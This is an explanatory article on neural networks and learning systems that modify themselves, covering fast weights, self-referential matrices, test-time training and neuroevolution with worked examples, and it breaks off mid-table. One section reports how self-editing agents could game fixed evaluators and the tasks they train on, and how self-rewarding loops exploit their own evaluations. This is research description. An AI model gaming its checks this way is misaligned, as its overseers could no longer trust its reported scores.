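# Neural networks and learning algorithms that modify themselves: how they work and when they may become practical

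## What does it mean for a learning system to modify itself?

A self-modifying learning system is a program that learns from experience and also changes part of how it learns. Most neural networks do not do this. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside them, but people wrote the training procedure, and it does not change as the network learns. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to automate the design of the procedure, the network's wiring, or the software around the network. This work is often described as meta-learning or recursive self-improvement. Meta-learning means using experience from many tasks to improve later learning. Recursive self-improvement is a more ambitious process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the AI better at producing the next. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers on self-improving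 AI published from 2024 to 2026. Of these, 74% date from 2026, though the sampling favoured recent work.

### How an ordinary network learns

A neural network is a long formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple functions. It repeats this over many layers to produce an output. The weights determine what the network computes, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

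A network with one weight, w, is enough to show this. It multiplies its input by w, which starts at 1. The training example has input 2 and correct answer 6, so w should be 3.

- The output is 1 × 2 = 2. With squared error as the loss, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16.
- The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (output − answer) × input, which is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16.
- The update is: new w = old w − learning rate × slope. With a learning rate of 0.1, w becomes 1 + 1.6 = 2.6.
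- The output is now 5.2 and the loss has dropped to 0.64. A second step gives w = 2.92 and a loss of about 0.026.

Only w changed. The update formula, the learning rate, the squared error and the form "weight times input" stayed the same. The update formula with its learning rate is an example of a learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes to the weights.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

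A poor learning rule can make the same network worse. With a learning rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first step moves w past its target to 5.8, and the loss rises from 16 to about 31. It is therefore useful to search for a good rate, and that search is a second learning process built around the first. The inner loop is ordinary learning on one task under a given rule. The outer loop is the slower process that changes the rule, structure or program that the inner loop uses.

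An evolutionary algorithm is one way to run the outer loop. It keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly varies, tests and selects them. For example, if the population holds the learning rates 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, their losses after two inner steps from w = 1 are about 2.07, 0.026 and 61. The search keeps 0.1 and makes two variants of it, 0.08 and 0.12, which have losses of about 0.27 and 0.00004. The 0.12 variant becomes the parent of the next round. The search needs only a score for each candidate, not a slope, so evolution can also work on things that have no slope, such as program code. Gradient descent can also run the outer loop if the inner loop's result changes smoothly with whatever the outer loop adjusts.

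Even this small example shows two drawbacks. The search took ten inner steps to tune one number, and for a real network each candidate may need a whole training run. The selected learning rate, 0.12, also suits only the task used to select it. If the network's input is 4 instead of 2, that rate makes the error nearly three times larger at every step. This is why it is important to evaluate a change with a held-out test, which uses problems that played no part in making or selecting the change.

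Some would not call this toy example meta-learning. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on the subject since the 1980s, reserves the term in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020) for systems whose initial learning algorithm is written in a universal programming language, with instructions that can change that code. Tuning a few settings does not qualify under his definition. The term is commonly used more loosely for any outer loop that improves later learning, but the strict definition identifies a distinct class of self-referential systems, whose modifiable parts include the parts that carry out the modification.

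### Three questions to ask of any system

A learning system that modifies itself may change its weights, its learning rule, its architecture (how the network's parts connect), the code of the optimizer that updates the weights, or its scaffold. A scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code around a language model that make it an agent, able to act in steps toward a goal. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), the model's weights and the scaffold, and counts only lasting changes to either as self-improvement. A chatbot that picks up a user's preferences but loses them when the conversation ends has made no lasting change to either.

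A learning system may be changed by a fixed outer algorithm, by another model, or by itself. Ren and colleagues use the term "self-improvement" for two cases. In the first, an agent's behaviour only produces data, which an outside training procedure then uses to update the weights. In the second, the agent's own actions edit its prompts, memory or code. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), an audit of papers that claim recursive self-improvement, instead tests whether the changed object includes the system that runs the improvement loop. A coding agent that speeds up someone's sorting routine fails that test, however many rounds it takes, but it passes if it rewrites the memory it will use in the next round.

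*When does it happen?* A change before deployment leaves time to check the result before anyone relies on it, but a change during use may not. Changes during use also differ in how long they last. According to Chen and colleagues, a revised answer lasts only as long as the task, a weight update made during use lasts for a session, and edits to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely.

Applied to four cases, the questions give quite different answers.

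| Case | What changes | What makes the change | When | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Weights | Gradient descent | Before deployment | Learning rule, architecture, loss |
| A learned rule, then frozen | The rule during the search; only weights afterwards | An outer loop changes the rule; the finished rule changes the weights | The rule before use; the weights on each new task | The outer loop and its score; after freezing, the rule as well |
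| A network that writes its own weights | Weights | The network's own outputs | While it processes an input sequence | Architecture, the read-and-write mechanism, the outer training procedure |
| An agent that edits its own code | Scaffold, sometimes including the code that proposes edits | The agent, by calling a language model | Between rounds of testing | The language model, the tasks, the evaluator |

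A learned rule that is then frozen is the case most likely to be mistaken for self-modification. Schmidhuber gives the example of MetaGenRL, a 2020 system that searches among simple loss functions for new reinforcement-learning algorithms (methods for learning from reward). The algorithms it finds work in environments quite unlike those used in the search. This is meta-learning by the common definition. But once people freeze such a rule, a network trained with it modifies itself no more than one trained with gradient descent, because both rules stay fixed during training, whatever their origin.

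A network that writes its own weights goes further because some of its outputs can change the connections that produce those outputs. However, gradient descent still sets the starting weights in Schmidhuber's designs from 1992 onward.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest example of an agent that edits its own code. The agent's predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrote its own code but relied on a fixed, handwritten step to produce the instructions for each rewrite. A second agent could improve that step, but it would itself be fixed, so improving it would require a third agent, and so on without end. Hyperagents avoid this regress by merging the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes changes into a single editable program. In each round, the surrounding loop picks parents from an archive, each parent writes a modified copy of itself, and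 the loop scores the copy and stores it if it runs. The part that makes the changes starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase.

### The part that stays fixed

Zhang and colleagues list the limits of "any part of the codebase". An agent can rewrite its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, along with the code that writes the next version. It cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule that picks parents. Zhang and colleagues add that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, execution environment and objective.

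Other work from 2026 draws the boundary between what can change and what stays fixed in different places. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), a supervising agent can edit the selection strategy, the summary of feedback and the use of the budget, but the two-phase loop around them stays fixed. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) adds a prediction step, so that an agent can revise a proposed edit before the loop tests it, but keeps the selection rule and evaluation protocols of Hyperagents. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes Hyperagents as also allowing changes to some of the steps that run the search, but not to the evaluator.

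Designers often keep the test of success fixed because a system that can change the test can improve its score without getting better at the task. In the earlier network with one weight, w = 1, the output is 2 and the correct answer is 6. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving w toward 3. A system that can overwrite the correct answer could instead change the 6 to a 2, which would cut the loss from 16 to 0 in one step. The network would still output 2 when it should output 6.

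*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes this as one of five "laws": if the measure of quality, its task set, the rule for releasing changes and the record of results are all out of the system's reach at every level, then a reported gain is a gain in capability. That seems too strong. The learning rate of 0.12 won on a test that nothing could edit, yet it failed on a larger input. Zhang and colleagues similarly concede that hiding the final test tasks from their agents prevents direct leakage but does not stop the agents from gaming the tasks they train on. Trusting a score therefore requires both a protected test and knowing whether the score comes from the same tasks that selected the changes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* checks the second condition, among other things.

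Some systems change the evaluator that judges them. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they cover concern the bounded kind. They report that when a model supplies its own rewards, the training loop tends to exploit weaknesses in the model's evaluations. Even these systems have fixed parts, since people still choose the training procedure and the benchmark used to decide whether it worked.

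In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the artist and writer Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is, given that something has to generate the signal for improvement and something has to change that signal. An all-or-nothing definition of self-modification is not much use, because requiring that nothing be fixed would exclude every working system, while accepting any lasting change would include an assistant that saves a note to its memory. It is more informative to say which parts a system can rewrite and which it cannot, because the fixed parts limit what it can become. An agent that edits its scaffold around a frozen model (one whose weights do not change) may get much more out of that model, but it cannot train new abilities into it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fixing selection and evaluation makes their experiments safer and more stable but prevents full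 self-modification.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a program that modifies itself is about as old as the programmable computer. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) asked the London Mathematical Society to imagine a machine whose "instruction tables", its program, could occasionally modify themselves. After running for some time, the program might have changed beyond recognition but still produce the kind of result its makers wanted, more efficiently. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more through independent work. In the printed text, *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, he also said that letting a machine alter its instructions provides a mechanism for learning from experience, "but this of course does not get us very far". He thought the machine would need contact with human beings to adapt to their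 standards, so its success would be judged by criteria from outside the machine.

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of compounding improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry" and all later machines to be designed by ultraintelligent ones. The machines in this argument build successors, so none needs to alter itself. Good also took for granted that a better designer would keep finding better designs at a useful rate, and declined to guess what principles those designs would use.

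In a set of slides, Schmidhuber (2017) dismisses this as "informal remarks" and presents his own diploma thesis as the first concrete design for recursively self-improving AI. The thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), does specify a mechanism. It treats every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and applies those strategies to themselves under evolutionary pressure. In one version, an evolutionary search over programs is applied to evolutionary search itself, with further levels above that. The thesis was partly inspired by EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, which could rewrite its own rules of thumb. According to Ren and colleagues, a group that includes Schmidhuber, EURISKO's success depended heavily on a human user who judged its output and removed unproductive rules.

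The thesis makes more modest claims than the slides. Its abstract says the experiments "are not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference", and it describes the computers of 1987 as clearly too weak for self-reference to be likely to emerge in any reasonable time.

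## How can a network change its own weights while it is running?

A network can change its own weights while it runs if some of its outputs act as instructions for changing them. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, worked this idea out for a recurrent network, one whose activity at each time step feeds into the next. Every connection in the network has a binary address, and extra inputs and outputs let the network operate on its own weights:

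- Some inputs carry the network's latest errors.
- One group of outputs gives the address of a weight to read, and that weight's value arrives at a special input one step later.
- Another group of outputs gives the address of a weight to change, and one further output sets the amount to add.

Ten address outputs are enough for 1,000 connections, because ten binary digits can form 1,024 addresses. The connections that lead to the address outputs have addresses too, so the network can change the parts it uses to make changes.

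Schmidhuber showed that, given enough units and time, such a network could compute any computable rule for turning weights and errors into weight changes. He also derived the equations for training the starting weights by gradient descent, but he did not show that gradient descent would find starting weights that use this ability well. The paper contains no experiments, and a companion paper, *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, calls the design a thought experiment. Schmidhuber expected training to get stuck often, at settings where every small change makes the loss worse. The amount of computation was also prohibitive, since it grows slightly faster than the square of the number of connections. With 1,000 connections, each time step takes on the order of ten million operations.

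Even in theory, part of the system stays fixed. "There is no way of making everything adaptive," Schmidhuber wrote, because the outer training must always favour weights that produce lower errors. After each sequence, the network also discards its final weights and returns to the trained starting weights. Schmidhuber called this a major criticism of the method and suggested keeping the final weights whenever they performed better than the best set so far.

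### The delta rule

Changing one weight at a time is slow. Schmidhuber had also proposed a faster arrangement in 1991, with two networks. A slow network, whose weights stay fixed after training, reads each input and produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It writes the pair into the fast weights of a second network, which should then return the value when it receives the key. The original version simply added each new pair to what was already there. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, replaced this with the delta rule, an error-correcting method from 1960:

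new W = W + β (v − Wk) ⊗ k

W is the matrix of fast weights, k the key, v the value to store and β the rate. The matrix currently returns Wk for that key, so the term in brackets is the error. The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, a table of the products of every number in one list with every number in the other.

For example, let W be [[1, 0], [0, 1]], with key (1, 0), target value (0.5, 0.5) and rate 0.5.

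- The matrix returns (1, 0) for this key.
- The error is (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5), and half of that is (−0.25, 0.25).
- The outer product with (1, 0) puts those two numbers in the first column and zeros in the second.
- The new W is [[0.75, 0], [0.25, 1]].

The matrix now returns (0.75, 0.25) for the key, which is halfway to the target. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), so the write did not change the other stored pair. Adding half the value without subtracting the old answer would have made the matrix return (1.25, 0.25), whose first number is further from the target than before.

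The delta rule is one step of gradient descent on a loss equal to half the squared distance between Wk and v. The gradient of this loss with respect to W is (Wk − v) ⊗ k, so a step against it gives the formula above. *Muir* (2026), a paper on efficient language-model layers, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, both describe the rule this way. The network therefore runs an inner loop of learning as it reads its input. In DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues built on this rule, the slow weights also choose a rate for each input. But the slow weights don't change after training, so the way DeltaNet picks keys, values and rates is fixed.

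### A matrix that sets its own targets

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, merged the slow and fast networks into a single matrix W. For each input x, it goes through three steps:

- W multiplies φ(x) to produce an output y, a key k, a query q and a rate β.
- W multiplies φ(k) to get the value it currently stores under the key, and φ(q) to get a new value to put there.
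- The delta rule then gives W ← W + σ(β)(Wφ(q) − Wφ(k)) ⊗ φ(k).

The function φ turns a list into positive numbers that add up to 1, and σ keeps the rate between 0 and 1. With two inputs and two outputs, W has seven rows: two for y, two for k, two for q and one for β. The update can alter all seven, so if the same input arrives again, it may produce a different key, query and rate, as well as a different output.

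The earlier example shows what happens when the matrix supplies its own target. Keep the 2×2 matrix, the key (1, 0) and the rate 0.5, leave out φ, and let the query be (0.5, 0.5). The first step is the same as before, because the identity matrix returns (0.5, 0.5) for that query. The second step differs:

| | Outside target | Target from W itself |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stored after step 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) |
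| Target at step 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.375, 0.625) |
| Answer stored after step 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.5625, 0.4375) |
| Where repeated steps lead | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

The first write changed W, so the same query now retrieves a different target. In the full system, the key, the query and the rate would change as well. These changes help only if the outer loop has found starting weights from which they lead to useful ones. The starting weights are the only part of the layer that gradient descent trains, so they have to encode both the first answers and the method for revising those answers.

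A separate network for adjusting the slow weights would have fixed weights of its own, and adjusting those would require yet another network. Using a single matrix avoids this regress, as Hyperagents also do. The update formula, φ, σ and the layers around the matrix remain fixed.

### Does self-reference help?

DeltaNet is the most informative baseline for this design because it also writes fast weights but cannot change how it writes them. Irie and colleagues compared the two on three kinds of tasks.

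In the few-shot tests, the network reads a few labelled images from five classes not used in training, then classifies a new image. Random guessing would score 20%. In the sequential test, the network classifies a stream of images that switches without warning from handwritten characters (the Omniglot dataset) to photographs (Mini-ImageNet), and it receives each correct label one step late. In the last test, one agent learns six games from ProcGen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels. It trains on 200 levels of each game and then plays levels it has never seen.

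| Test | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix | Another baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, 1 example per class | 97.2% | 97.4% | 99.1% (SNAIL) |
| Photographs, 1 example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% | 45.1% (SNAIL) |
| Photographs, 5 examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% | 55.2% (SNAIL) |
| Stream, characters first | 92.2% | 92.3% | |
| Stream, then photographs | 50.4% | 53.3% | |
| Six games, new levels (score) | 18.6 | 20.0 | 15.3 (self-modification switched off) |

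SNAIL is a general-purpose sequence model that uses attention. Methods built specifically for few-shot learning did even better, and one reached 67.1% on photographs when given five examples.

Self-reference made little difference in the few-shot tests. Most of the self-referential matrix's three-point lead in the stream seems to come from learning the photographs better, rather than from adapting to the change. When Irie and colleagues ran the stream in reverse, with the photographs first, the matrix led on them by 53.5% to 50.7% before any switch. In the games, the gap of 1.4 points between the two systems is smaller than the standard deviation of either score.

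The games do give good evidence for fast weights in general. On new levels, a plain network scored 16.4 and an LSTM, which has a conventional memory, scored 15.7, both below the two systems that rewrite weights. When Irie and colleagues wiped the self-referential matrix's changes at regular intervals, its score fell to 16.1, so the changes have to build up over a whole game to be useful. However, the rates the matrix set for itself varied little, staying between 0.50 and 0.65.

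The self-referential agent was also slower, processing about 1,700 game steps a second, against 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for the plain network. Training was unreliable too, and in many few-shot configurations an unlucky random start left the network at chance accuracy for the entire run. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) later replaced the attention layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, with the same kind of matrix.

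### Attention, fast weights and in-context learning

Fast weights are closely related to attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier parts of a text. An attention layer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a key, a value and a query. It compares the current token's query with every earlier key and returns a mixture of the earlier values, in which the values with the best-matching keys count most. A function called softmax turns the match scores into the proportions of the mixture.

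Without softmax, an attention layer becomes a fast-weight network. Suppose the earlier keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with values 3 and 5, and the query is (0.5, 0.5). Attention gives each key a match score of 0.5 and returns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. A fast-weight network first writes both pairs into a matrix, [3, 5], then multiplies it by the query, which also gives 4. Schlag and colleagues showed that the two calculations are equivalent in general, apart from a normalising step. Layers that compute attention this way, usually with a simpler function in place of softmax, are called linear attention layers.

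The shortcut saves a lot of memory. Ordinary attention stores every key and value, so its memory grows with the length of the text and its total computation grows with the square of that length. A fast-weight matrix stays the same size, but this limits how much it can store. For example, if each key consists of two numbers, only two keys can be at right angles to each other. A third must overlap with at least one of them, which causes their stored values to mix. Longer keys raise this limit but don't remove it. Schlag and colleagues introduced the delta rule so that a full memory could replace old entries.

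The same comparison helps to explain in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its stored weights. As it reads the prompt, a standard transformer stores only a growing list of keys and values. A linear-attention model instead builds a matrix of fast weights, which it later discards. Better performance after a few examples is therefore not evidence that a model has rewritten its stored weights.

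### Plasticity under the network's control

A network can also modify itself without writing keys and values. In *Backpropamine* (2020), Miconi, Rawal and colleagues gave each connection a fixed weight plus a changeable part, called a trace. The trace grows when the neurons at both ends of the connection are active together, which is an old idea about how brains learn. The network also outputs a signal, M, that scales every change to the traces, so the network controls its own modification. The name refers to dopamine, which plays a similar role in the brain.

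For example, a connection might have a fixed weight of 0.4 and a plasticity coefficient of 0.5, which scales the trace. If both neurons have activity 1 and M is 0.6, the trace rises from 0 to 0.6 and the effective weight becomes 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If M is −0.6, the effective weight falls to 0.1, and if M is 0, it stays at 0.4. The traces return to zero at the start of each episode. Between episodes, gradient descent trains the fixed weights and the plasticity coefficients. Researchers had previously evolved small networks of this kind, but Miconi and colleagues trained much larger ones.

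In one task, the network had one episode of 200 steps to learn from rewards which of four random patterns was the target. Networks with the M signal learned to do this, while networks with automatic plasticity or no plasticity failed. The gains on language were much smaller. Miconi and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. An ordinary LSTM scored 104.26, one with automatic plasticity scored 103.80, and the best version with the M signal scored 102.48. In a larger model, the signal reduced perplexity from 62.48 to 61.44. Both models improved by a little under 2% overall, and most of the smaller model's gain came from letting the network control its own plasticity.

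### Language models that train as they read

Recent work on language models often uses "test-time training" to mean updating some of a model's weights by gradient descent as it reads its input. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) groups this method with linear attention and DeltaNet because all three store information from earlier tokens in a compact state and use it to process later tokens.

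Most such methods need a new kind of layer and therefore a new model. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo et al., 2026) instead reuses a matrix that every transformer already has, at the end of its feedforward blocks. The model reads a chunk of text, typically 512 to 1,024 tokens, with the current matrix. Before reading the next chunk, it updates the matrix to map the activity at each position closer to information about the tokens that come next. The update is simply added to the matrix, without the delta rule's error correction, so a computer can calculate the updates for all the chunks in parallel.

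Feng and colleagues tested the method on RULER, a benchmark for finding and using information in long texts. They gave two copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the same further training, one with the updates and one without. The updates raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at about 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000 tokens, but lowered it from 96.6% to 96.1% at 4,000 tokens. Two larger models gained 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens. These improvements are useful but modest. The "drop-in" method still required about 35 billion tokens of further training for Qwen3-4B. The matrix returns to its trained state at the end of each document.

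Researchers have not yet settled on the best target or the best place to keep the fast weights. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* uses the model's own internal representation of the next position as its target. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), all the layers read and write one shared memory instead of each keeping its own.

None of these methods changes how the model produces its updates. Google researchers went further in that direction with an architecture called Hope, which Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) present in *Nested Learning*. They view a model as a set of learning processes running at different speeds, with pre-training as the slowest. Hope has two parts:

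- In the self-modifying part, small networks produce the key, the value, the learning rate and the rate of forgetting. Each one also generates its own target from its current weights and takes a gradient step toward it. Only the weights that produce the query stay fixed.
- The other part is a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different intervals. A slow block can keep information that a fast one has overwritten.

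To make training fast enough, Hope computes the keys and targets for each chunk of text from the weights at the end of the previous chunk. A change to how it learns therefore takes effect only when the next chunk begins.

With 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and reasoning tests. Titans, an earlier Google design with a simpler fast-weight memory, averaged 56.8%, a transformer 53.4% and DeltaNet 51.4%. Behrouz and colleagues also removed or froze Hope's components one at a time. Freezing the network that produces values lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 55.1%, the largest drop, while removing the multi-speed blocks lowered it by only 0.8 points. This is better evidence for self-modification in language models than the comparison of Irie and colleagues' matrix with DeltaNet, although it comes from small models.

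Hope is still much worse than a transformer at retrieving exact details. In a test of finding one of several marked items in about 16,000 tokens of text, it scored 14.8% and the transformer scored 61.4%. Behrouz and colleagues also tested continual learning, where a model must learn new things without losing old ones. For the tests on classifying ever more categories of text, they took Llama-3 models, gave their feedforward blocks different update speeds and left out the self-modifying part, so the results provide little evidence about self-modification. They state that forgetting remains unsolved in general.

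Self-modification can also make a network unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applied the self-modifying part to image recognition and found that unconstrained updates created a "stability barrier". It addressed this by controlling the size of each update, which reintroduced a hand-designed limit on a part that was meant to set its own updates.

### Is this only another form of memory?

A reasonable objection is that these networks merely store information in a matrix and do not modify themselves in any interesting sense. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that self-modification is hard to separate from memory. They chose games in which memory gives no advantage, as the LSTM's score confirms, and rewriting weights still helped. This does not fully answer the objection, because the update equations never change, so one can always describe the matrix as the state of a fixed program.

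But that description would fit any self-modifying program, and the word "memory" can also cover ordinary training. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that a linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to one that stores its training examples and applies attention to them. Behrouz and colleagues likewise count every update that an input causes as a memory. If pre-training is also memory, calling fast weights "just memory" does not distinguish them from learning.

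A more useful question is whether what a network stores changes how it stores the next thing. It does in Irie and colleagues' matrix and in Hope, but not in a single DeltaNet layer, where fixed weights determine the keys and rates. This can affect what a network computes. One test in the Hope paper is parity, which means deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. On one of its two test sets, a transformer scored 0% and DeltaNet 10.1%, while both self-modifying designs scored 100%. An LSTM, whose weights stay fixed as it runs, also scored 100%, so self-modification is not the only way to get this ability.

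The objection applies most strongly to lasting improvement. The game-playing agent loses its changes at the end of each episode, and Feng and colleagues' models lose theirs at the end of each document. Behrouz and colleagues say that in test-time training generally, what the model has learned disappears with the context. A good change found in one sequence therefore does not help with the next, and only the outer loop improves the system over time. Irie and colleagues say that they would need new tasks to measure whether their network can improve itself, and warn that its changes may not preserve the objective it was trained for. Lasting gains would require something like a language model that edits its stored weights.

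### What is in use now

Some large language models now use the delta rule, but in the version whose slow weights stay fixed. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, three quarters of the layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 are Gated DeltaNet layers. These layers write the prediction error into a matrix, as in the worked example, and add a gate that controls how much of the old matrix to keep. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which traces how such models reach their answers, also describes separate controls for keeping and writing.

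Each matrix in Qwen3.5 stores 16,384 numbers (128 × 128), however long the text is. An ordinary attention unit with keys and values of length 128 would store 25.6 million numbers after 100,000 tokens. The remaining quarter of Qwen3.5's layers use full attention, which keeps every key and value and can retrieve details that a fixed-size matrix would mix together.

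## How does evolution find learning rules, and can it evolve itself?

A network that rewrites its weights as it runs usually loses the changes when the sequence ends, but in an evolutionary algorithm, a candidate that scores well passes its changes on to its offspring. When the candidates are neural networks, researchers call this neuroevolution. Normally an outside program makes the mutations and picks the parents, but a few recent systems let the network make its own mutations.

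### What evolution can change in a network

The simplest target is the weights, which the program mutates by adding a small random number to each.

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen developed in 2002, evolves the connections as well. It starts with very simple networks, and mutations add neurons and connections. Each new connection gets a history marker, so that the program can match corresponding connections when two differently wired networks produce a child. NEAT also groups similar networks into species, which gives a new structure time to prove useful before it competes with the whole population. *TRON* (2026), which also uses species, adjusts the size of mutations according to a network's score and how long its species has stagnated.

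Evolving every connection separately becomes impractical in large networks. HyperNEAT instead evolves a small network that generates a large one. The small network takes the positions of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. A layer that links 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights, but evolution only has to adjust the small network. The small network can also produce regular patterns, such as symmetry, without evolution having to find each weight separately.

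Evolution can also work on local plasticity rules, which change a connection using only the activity at its two ends. In Hebb's rule, the idea behind the traces in Backpropamine, the change is η × V × E, where E is the input, V the output and η the learning rate. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) contrasts it with Oja's rule, η × V × (E − Vw), where w is the connection's weight, which stops the weight from growing forever. If the input and weight are both 1, the output is 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, Hebb's rule then adds 0.1 to the weight, and will add more next time because the output will be larger, while Oja's rule adds nothing.

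In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), η evolved along with the network. On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the evolved values were negative, which weakens connections between neurons that are active together. On Acrobot, another control task, the values stayed near zero, with mixed signs. This shows that evolution can fit a rule to a task, but not that the rule helped much, because networks reached the top CartPole score within one or two generations with or without plasticity.

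*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) cites a 2003 conclusion by Stanley and colleagues that evolving fixed recurrent networks worked better than evolving plasticity rules. It attributes this result to rules that changed each connection using only the activity of the two neurons it joins. Its own rules also multiply the change by a reward signal. It keeps these rules fixed and evolves the wiring with NEAT, whereas a 2020 study by Najarro and Risi evolved the rules for networks with random starting weights.

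### When evolution is worth its cost

Evolution has a clear advantage on tasks that provide a score but no gradient. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, the score depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about whether it knows the answer. Standard backpropagation, which calculates gradients layer by layer, treats the two answers as independent inputs and provides no gradient for the relation between them.

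Evolution can also estimate a gradient. In the earlier network with one weight, w = 1, gradient descent calculated a slope of −16. Testing the weights 1.1 and 0.9 gives losses of 14.44 and 17.64. Dividing the difference, −3.2, by the distance between the weights, 0.2, also gives −16. Modern evolution strategies estimate the gradient for all the weights at once. They add random noise to the weights of many copies of a network, score the copies, and shift the original weights in the direction of the noise that gave the best scores. However, each copy tests only one random direction, and a large network has billions.

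Evolution strategies also take up memory, since each copy needs its own set of noise. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduced the memory needed by building the noise for each weight matrix from two short lists of numbers. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix then needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. This made training models with billions of weights about a hundred times faster at large population sizes. They also trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576. The model used only 8-bit integers, which are awkward for gradient descent. Its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer trained with basic gradient descent, though the two models also differ in architecture.

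Fine-tuning an existing language model seems to need far fewer copies. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used only 30 per step to adjust every weight in models of up to 8 billion weights. They tested the method on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A 3-billion-weight Qwen model's score rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, while GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, reached 32.5% at best.

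A later study did not reproduce that advantage. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used Qiu and colleagues' evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO, and GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. With the 1-billion-weight Llama model, evolution scored about the same on Countdown in both studies (16.8% and 15.2%), but GRPO went from at most 14.5% to 37.6%, so the original GRPO baseline was probably weak.

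Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution damaged abilities the model already had. As training on Countdown continued, a Qwen model's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10%, while the version trained with GRPO stayed stable. Evolution had moved the weights about a thousand times further from their starting values than GRPO had, because it adds random noise to every weight, including those irrelevant to the task. Evolution is therefore a reasonable choice where gradients are unavailable or very awkward to use, but there is little reason to prefer it where they work well.

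### How a mutation size evolves

Sarkar and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues chose the size of the mutations by hand. An older kind of evolution strategy lets it evolve. Each candidate carries its own mutation size, σ, alongside its weights. To make a child, the program first changes the size:

σ' = σ · exp(τz)

Here z is a random number, usually between −2 and 2, and τ controls how fast sizes can change. The program then uses the new size, σ', to mutate the weights. The exponential keeps σ' positive and makes doubling as likely as halving. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) gives τ as roughly 1/√n for n weights, so τ is about 1 for a single weight and 0.01 for 10,000 weights. With 10,000 weights, sizes therefore change by about 1% per generation.

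The one-weight network again starts with w = 1, a target of 3 and a loss of 16. In this example, σ is 0.5, τ is 1, and the parent has four children. Each child's step is its second random number times σ', so that number sets the step's direction and its length relative to σ'.

| Child | z | New size σ' | Second random number | New w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
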